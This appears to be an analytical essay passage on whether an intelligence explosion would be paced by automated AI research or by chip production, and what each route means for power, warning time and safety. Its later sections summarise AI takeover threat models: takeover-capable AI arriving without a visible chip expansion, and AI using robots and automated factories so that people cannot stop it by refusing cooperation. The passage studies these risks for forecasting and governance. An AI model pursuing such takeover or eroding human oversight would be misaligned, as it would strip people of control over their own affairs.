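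Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which would make a software explosion plausible.

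But the most useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the company's best models. Those models were growing quickly, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though compute was getting cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that more thinking is useless without more experiments.

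The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of experiments. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts and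 tools, need little compute to test.

Davidson and Houlden add that growth in compute hasn't increased the number of experiments researchers can run at the scale of the best models, because those models have grown too. If so, holding compute constant would slow research less than it seems to. They also cite interviews for AI 2027 in which AI researchers expected their progress to slow by only 40% with a tenth of the compute.

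These replies make a large early burst of progress believable, but they are less convincing for an explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude, because each way of saving compute eventually reaches a limit. Small experiments will also miss some useful ideas if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the most important past innovations helped much more at large scale.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. If thinking could easily replace experiments and their other settings stayed the same, *s* would be 2.4 instead of 1.2. With any elasticity below 1, the loop would eventually die out unless each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu note that if discoveries did become easier in this way, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

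Forethought doesn't expect a shortage of training data to stop the software loop, because software progress also reduces the amount of data a model needs. This argument is weaker if much of past algorithmic progress came from people collecting and filtering better data, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible.

### When algorithms have to wait for chips

If experiments are the main limit on algorithmic progress, chip production sets the pace of that progress too. On the estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, the efficiency of algorithms would grow almost as fast as the compute available for experiments. An AI company could automate all of its researchers and still have to wait for new chips to test new ideas.

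The new algorithms might also need more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI capability equals training compute multiplied by the lower of training compute and algorithm quality. If compute is 10 and algorithm quality is 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves capability at 100, while ten times the compute raises it to 100 × 100 = 10,000, because there is then enough compute to make full use of the existing algorithms.

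They don't claim that AI works this way. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large amounts of compute because they expected to keep buying more of it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers might look for a different kind of algorithm.

Cunningham and colleagues also work out when software and economic loops are strong enough in combination. If we leave out data and let algorithms and training compute contribute equally to effective compute, their condition for acceleration becomes

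*s* + *y* + *ey* > 1

Here *s* measures the returns to AI's own research. *y* is the number of times spending on chips doubles when effective compute doubles, and *e* is the number of times algorithms eventually double in efficiency when research compute doubles. The last term is there because AI's earnings also pay for chips that speed up research.

If *s* = 0.3, *y* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the software loop alone would die out, and so would reinvestment with frozen algorithms. Combined, they give 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.05, just enough for acceleration. The strict chip production thesis needs *y* alone to be above 1. Recent revenue growth suggests *y* is around 0.65, in which case *s* would only have to exceed 0.35 for acceleration, even if extra research compute were useless.

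This makes a combined explosion look much easier than one driven by either loop alone. However, the condition assumes that more spending buys proportionally more compute, which isn't true while fabs are at full capacity. The combined loop could therefore be strong enough in theory and still take many years to start.

In Davidson and colleagues' model of research sectors, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI learns to do new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's model keeps the number of chips fixed, but it suggests a way that more chips could help. In that model, AI research labour depends on the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently they are used. Efficiency is the limiting factor in 80% of the simulations, and extra chips would compensate for it.

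### How much AI research AI already does

AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he met at these companies coded entirely through AI systems, and increasingly had AI write the tests and check the code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, and AI output per researcher more than doubled with that model.

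According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the start. The increase shows that OpenAI's researchers suddenly found coding agents much more useful, but it doesn't show how many discoveries the agents made.

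Tests of what AI can do by itself have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI companies' own tests, models generally did better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solved few complex debugging problems. These tests differ from the real problems of training a language model. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

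Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the papers came from CRUX, a Princeton project that also tests companies' claims about self-improving AI.

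A poor result can partly reflect how researchers set up the test. MINT Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a reasoning test rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after a change let it keep its earlier reasoning and manage its memory better. Kirgis and colleagues also tested only two research questions, and AI companies have released better models since. Still, AI seems much better at the engineering in AI research than at taking a whole project to a result that experts accept.

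Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this help is enough for the software loop to sustain itself. In their model, that would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by about 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points. Even if that is correct, the increase is only 9% per point, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4.

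The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because engineering is only part of research. But the benefit of each extra point seems to be growing. We can't use an average over the past two years to predict what will happen once AI can do the tasks that still hold researchers up.

### Which loop would start first

Forethought expects the software loop to start first and the chip production loop last, based on how hard the work in each is to automate. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies can observe their own work and generate the data they need to automate it. Chip research depends more on specialist knowledge that engineers pass on to one another, and many of its experiments are physical. Chip production also needs robots for everything from mining to running fabs.

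This order makes sense for automation, but reinvestment doesn't have to follow it. AI companies already use their revenue to buy chips from factories that people build and run. The chip production loop may therefore have started before the software loop, though in its weaker form.

Chip production might not gain much from starting first. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year, algorithms stand still, and AI can do all AI research five years from now. The number of chips will have grown 32-fold by then, which is about half a GPT-sized jump. Davidson and Houlden's forecast implies that automated research would then more likely than not add a whole jump within a year. Chip production would be the main cause of an explosion only if automated research arrived much later or quickly ran out of improvements.

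Forethought considers three outcomes fairly plausible. In the gradual one, progress accelerates only after AI has automated chip production as well as research. In the bumpy one, software improves by about three orders of magnitude in a burst, and the hardware feedback loops then slowly drive further progress. In the rapid one, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to build chips and fabs. Chip production has to start the explosion only in the gradual outcome. In the bumpy one, it could determine whether the explosion resumes after stalling.

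The table compares the two routes. The start date is when the loop might become strong.

| | Automated AI research | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | When AI can do nearly all AI research, including finding good ideas | Reinvestment may have started; automation needs AI and robots that can do nearly all the work |
| **Delay in each round** | About three months to train a model | Two to three years to build a fab, unless AI shortens this |
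| **Strength of returns** | About 1.2 doublings per doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | Probably below 1 for reinvestment with frozen algorithms; about 1 or more for full automation |
| **Forethought's chance of acceleration** | About 50% | About 80% |
| **Room to grow** | 6 to 16 OOMs | 4 to 5 OOMs on Earth |
| **Quality of evidence** | Useful data on past research, but little on fixed chips or full automation | Good data on today's factories, but little on how fast robots could copy the EUV supply chain |

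Forethought's 50% estimate comes from an essay published before Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about 60%. Both are too rough for the difference to be meaningful. Chip production is more likely to accelerate because it has constant returns to scale, but the 80% estimate applies only once robots can do all the work.

Software has more room to grow, but how much is also very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, compared with about 10<sup>24</sup> for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would cut training compute by about four orders of magnitude, and they allow for two to six. The remaining four to ten orders of magnitude would have to come from learning more efficiently than people do, for example by using better data, and nobody has observed gains of that size.

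### Who expects which route

AI 2027 predicts a fast software explosion within a few years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that takeoff could last anywhere from years to seconds. Davidson and Houlden describe their position as intermediate. They think a tenfold speed-up averaged over a year is possible, but that a 30-fold one would require a major change in how AI works. Their model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the central scenario in AI 2027.

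The best-known members of the slower camp are Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work across the economy. They expect AI's largest effects to come from this broad automation, not from AI research alone. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu said they expected transformative AI in 2045 or later, and stressed the need for more hardware and complementary innovations. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than one order of magnitude.

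The disagreement is smaller than the labels suggest. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that many sceptics accept that automated research would speed up progress at first, but think a shortage of ideas or compute would then stop it from accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu also helped to build GATE, a model in which investment and automation cause explosive economic growth. They disagree with the faster camp mainly about whether AI could become vastly more capable before it had transformed the rest of the economy.

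Those who expect a slower takeoff are probably right that AI research can't stay independent of the chip supply for long. But the alternative, broad automation, requires AI to do many jobs that are harder to automate and check than programming. If AI first learned to do AI research well, even a tenfold improvement in algorithms would let the same chips run far more AI workers and train better ones, which would also help with broad automation.

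AI companies could settle some of this with experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then measuring their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling researchers helped almost as much as doubling both, the software loop would look stronger. If it helped very little, the supply of chips would limit progress even if AI research were fully automated.

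## What would differ for power and safety if chip production set the pace

Either better software or growing chip production could eventually lead to AI far more capable than people. But which one sets the pace would affect which companies and countries are in charge along the way, and how much time everyone else has to react.

### When the world has to wait for factories

Chip production matters to a different degree in each of Forethought's three scenarios. In the gradual scenario, progress can't accelerate until AI and robots make more chips, so chip production sets the pace almost from the beginning. The early years would feel much like the present because AI would improve about as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, but eventually each doubling would take only months.

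In the bumpy scenario, chip production sets the pace for the long period after the software burst stalls. AI would already be better than people at AI research when that period began, and whoever ran the burst would start with a large lead.

In the **rapid** scenario, the software burst hasn't noticeably slowed by the time AI speeds up the building of chips and fabs. Chip production could still supply much of the later growth, but somebody would already control superhuman AI by then.

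Forethought notes that there has been little strategic thinking about the first two scenarios, in which AI becomes vastly superhuman only after long delays and a lot of building.

### Who would gain power

A software explosion can run on existing chips, so it favours whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms, which at the moment means American companies. In 2025, the United States hosted 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15%, according to Epoch AI figures in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Forethought thinks that a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country, or even one company.

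If progress also required better chips, the leader would need the firms that make them in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If progress required many more chips, the leader would need mines, builders and power plants too. Forethought expects this last case to spread power most widely, and to give a larger role to countries, such as China and Saudi Arabia, that can expand their industry quickly.

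Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how factory owners might benefit even if the United States led in AI. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the country. American AI might design a new robot and guide German workers through building it, but the factory would still be in Germany. Competition between several AI companies would drive down the price of AI labour, and the German firm could keep most of the gains. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains. Competition in AI, as well as the location of factories, would therefore affect how widely a chip-led explosion spread power.

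The essay also considers whether the leading country could outgrow everyone else. Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one country starts twice as large as another. In this model, the larger country's output becomes infinite in a finite time, and by then the smaller country's has only doubled. With equal and constant growth rates, the larger country would stay exactly twice as large. A small lead in chip production would therefore turn into dominance much more easily if production became cheaper as it grew (β above 1). If robots only copied existing factories, the country that reinvested more would gain on the other.

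Trade and imitation would make it harder to pull ahead. Countries that trade freely grow together, and the United States has only about a quarter of world output. The United States and its allies have more than half, so they could outgrow the rest if they stayed united and kept new technology to themselves. According to the essay, this is plausible, but it is unclear whether they could stop other countries from buying robots and chips, taking them apart and copying them.

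### What control of ASML is worth

Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that medium-sized countries become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, and gives ASML as an example. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines should be about as strong a position as such a country can have.

Hosting ASML gave the Netherlands less leverage than one might expect. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior US and Dutch officials about negotiations from 2022 to 2024, when Washington wanted the Dutch to stop selling advanced DUV machines to China. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 but let ASML continue some shipments for another year, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Washington could have used a rule that applies US export law to foreign goods made with American technology, but it held back, mainly to preserve good relations with its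 allies. None of the former US officials said they had been worried about Dutch retaliation. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so a Dutch attempt to cut off the United States would also have wrecked ASML's business.

Dylan concludes that a country gains real leverage from a product only if its opponent can't easily replace the product, would lose more from a cutoff than the country would, and can't force the country to give in by retaliating.

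The second condition would be easier to meet in a chip explosion. In 2023, the US government wanted ASML to sell fewer machines to a rival, whereas a government trying to multiply its own fabs would need ASML to sell it more. But the Netherlands would still depend on the United States for parts, finance and security. It could probably demand higher prices and some influence over how the machines were used, but it probably couldn't veto American plans.

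### Whether China would gain

China could plausibly benefit if chip production set the pace. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's electricity supply that could help narrow its gap with the US in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that authoritarian countries might grow their industry faster because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. This could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively.

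In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, reinvesting everything cut the doubling time from 2.2 years to 1.2. At those rates, the faster-growing economy would double in size relative to the slower one every 2.6 years.

So far, however, China's electricity advantage hasn't given it more AI compute. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 81,000 H100e in operation in November 2026, 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They searched major Chinese hubs and found only two other sites that seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, which would still be far behind Colossus 2.

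National production figures also show China well behind. They are a useful check because comparing single sites could be misleading, since China might spread its chips over many smaller ones. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance. That gives Nvidia roughly 25 times as much new compute. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Somala and Bye don't expect China to produce its own until after 2030.

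Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in memory supply but falling further behind in chip quality. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times. Together, these changes would reduce Huawei's disadvantage in total compute by only about half.

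Horinger therefore gives strong reason to doubt that China would gain quickly, but is less relevant to an explosion that lasts 20 years. If China grew at Binder's faster rate and the United States at the slower one, China would need about 12 years to close a 25-fold gap. This assumes robots could already do all the work and chips could multiply as easily as the rest of the economy. China would benefit most from a late and long industrial phase, especially if it had its own EUV machines by then. In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill similarly discuss whether authoritarian regimes could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to AGI.

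### How much warning governments would get

The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a company could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to increase chip production more than tenfold above its trend. In their example, OpenAI sells AI labour to the Dutch company ASML, which greatly accelerates chip production. The world would then have clear evidence that AI was transformative, and building new fabs would slow what came next. OpenAI would also depend on ASML, which could give the Netherlands "a seat at the table" and a chance to push for safety measures.

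They think the world probably won't get this warning. If AI that surpasses top human experts arrives before 2040, they put the chance that takeover-capable AI is feasible without such an expansion at about 75%, and the chance that it arrives without one at about 60%. They don't count converting phone fabs to AI chips as an expansion, because it wouldn't require AI to transform the economy first. They say they could easily change these numbers. A commenter thinks the numbers are too high, because past AI progress came from increasing chips, spending and algorithms together, and sees no reason for algorithms to start improving faster than the other two just when AI becomes dangerous.

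A software explosion would be much harder to see from outside than one driven by chip production. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, companies use their newest systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Current reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

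New data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them through satellite images and permits, and reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses a similar approach. Fabs take longer to build, so outsiders could spot them two or three years before they produced chips.

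At Horinger, Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power each building could handle. Water vapour and blurred fan blades suggested that some of it was running. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which is narrow enough to show that Horinger is far behind Colossus 2. But satellite images can't show what a model can do or what its owner is using it for.

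Governments could also misread the construction of more fabs, which would at first look like a continuation of today's investment boom. Greenblatt and Mallen acknowledge that AI that only earned the money to pay for the expansion might be less convincing evidence than AI that did the work. The automation route would therefore provide a clearer warning than the reinvestment route.

### Chip supply as a brake

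A government that recognised the danger could slow a chip-led explosion by withholding lithography machines, chips or electricity. The export controls on China show that this can work at least partly, because they have held back Huawei's production, but they haven't kept Chinese AI companies far behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that these companies stayed close to the American frontier by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others in nearby countries and training on the outputs of American models. In November 2026, Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three.

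Such controls might not last through a slow explosion. If China develops its own EUV machines in the 2030s, American restrictions could become much less effective just as chip production starts to accelerate. A commenter on Greenblatt and Mallen's post argues that stopping China from developing powerful AI would be extremely difficult in the long run, because China could build its own supply chain and put factories and data centres underground.

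Withholding new chips would also do little against a software explosion on chips that companies already had, so governments would have to control how companies used them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, ways to pause particular workloads, and tools to check that countries keep to any agreement. It also warns that a government could abuse badly designed controls to slow every company except one it favoured.

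### Why a slower explosion could still be dangerous

Chip-led growth would give people longer to make AI safe, but that wouldn't necessarily reduce the danger. *The industrial explosion* points out that many ways for AI to take over involve new physical infrastructure. If a software explosion happened today, the resulting AI would need people to do most of its physical work. After a decade of chip-led growth, an AI might be able to use hundreds of millions of robots, along with automated mines, power plants and weapons factories, so people would be less able to stop it by refusing to cooperate.

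A larger industrial base would also make wars more destructive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a world economy that produces a thousand times as many nuclear warheads as exist today. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP might have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long economies have recently taken to double. A country that expected to fall that far behind might attack before that happened. In a chip-led explosion, it would have years to see the gap growing, and it would know where its rival's fabs were and could target them.

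80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment as the most concerning risk of a slower takeoff. People would lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their work, without any sudden seizure of power. A company might let AI make its investment decisions because its competitors do, and a government might replace officials and soldiers because AI is cheaper. Eventually, leaders would need the cooperation of far fewer people to take or keep power. Early warning helps less against this risk, because each step could seem sensible and there might never be an obvious moment to stop. Resisting could also put a country at a disadvantage, because if its people insisted on consuming more of its output, it would grow more slowly than its rivals.

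The slow phase might also speed up later. 80,000 Hours considers it quite likely that AI progress will continue after 2028, perhaps gradually slowing as compute becomes harder to scale up, and that researchers will overcome the last obstacles to a software loop sometime in the 2030s. Society would then have longer to prepare than in the AI 2027 scenario, but the takeoff might begin amid more intense conflict and with more robots already in place.

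If the number of chips doubled every year from 2028 to 2035, a software loop that started in 2035 would also have 128 times as many chips as one that started in 2028. Chip production would then have supplied the chips for the sudden explosion that it had seemed to replace. Governments that had spent those years watching fabs and data centres might notice very little when the explosion began, because the new algorithms would run on chips that companies had already installed.
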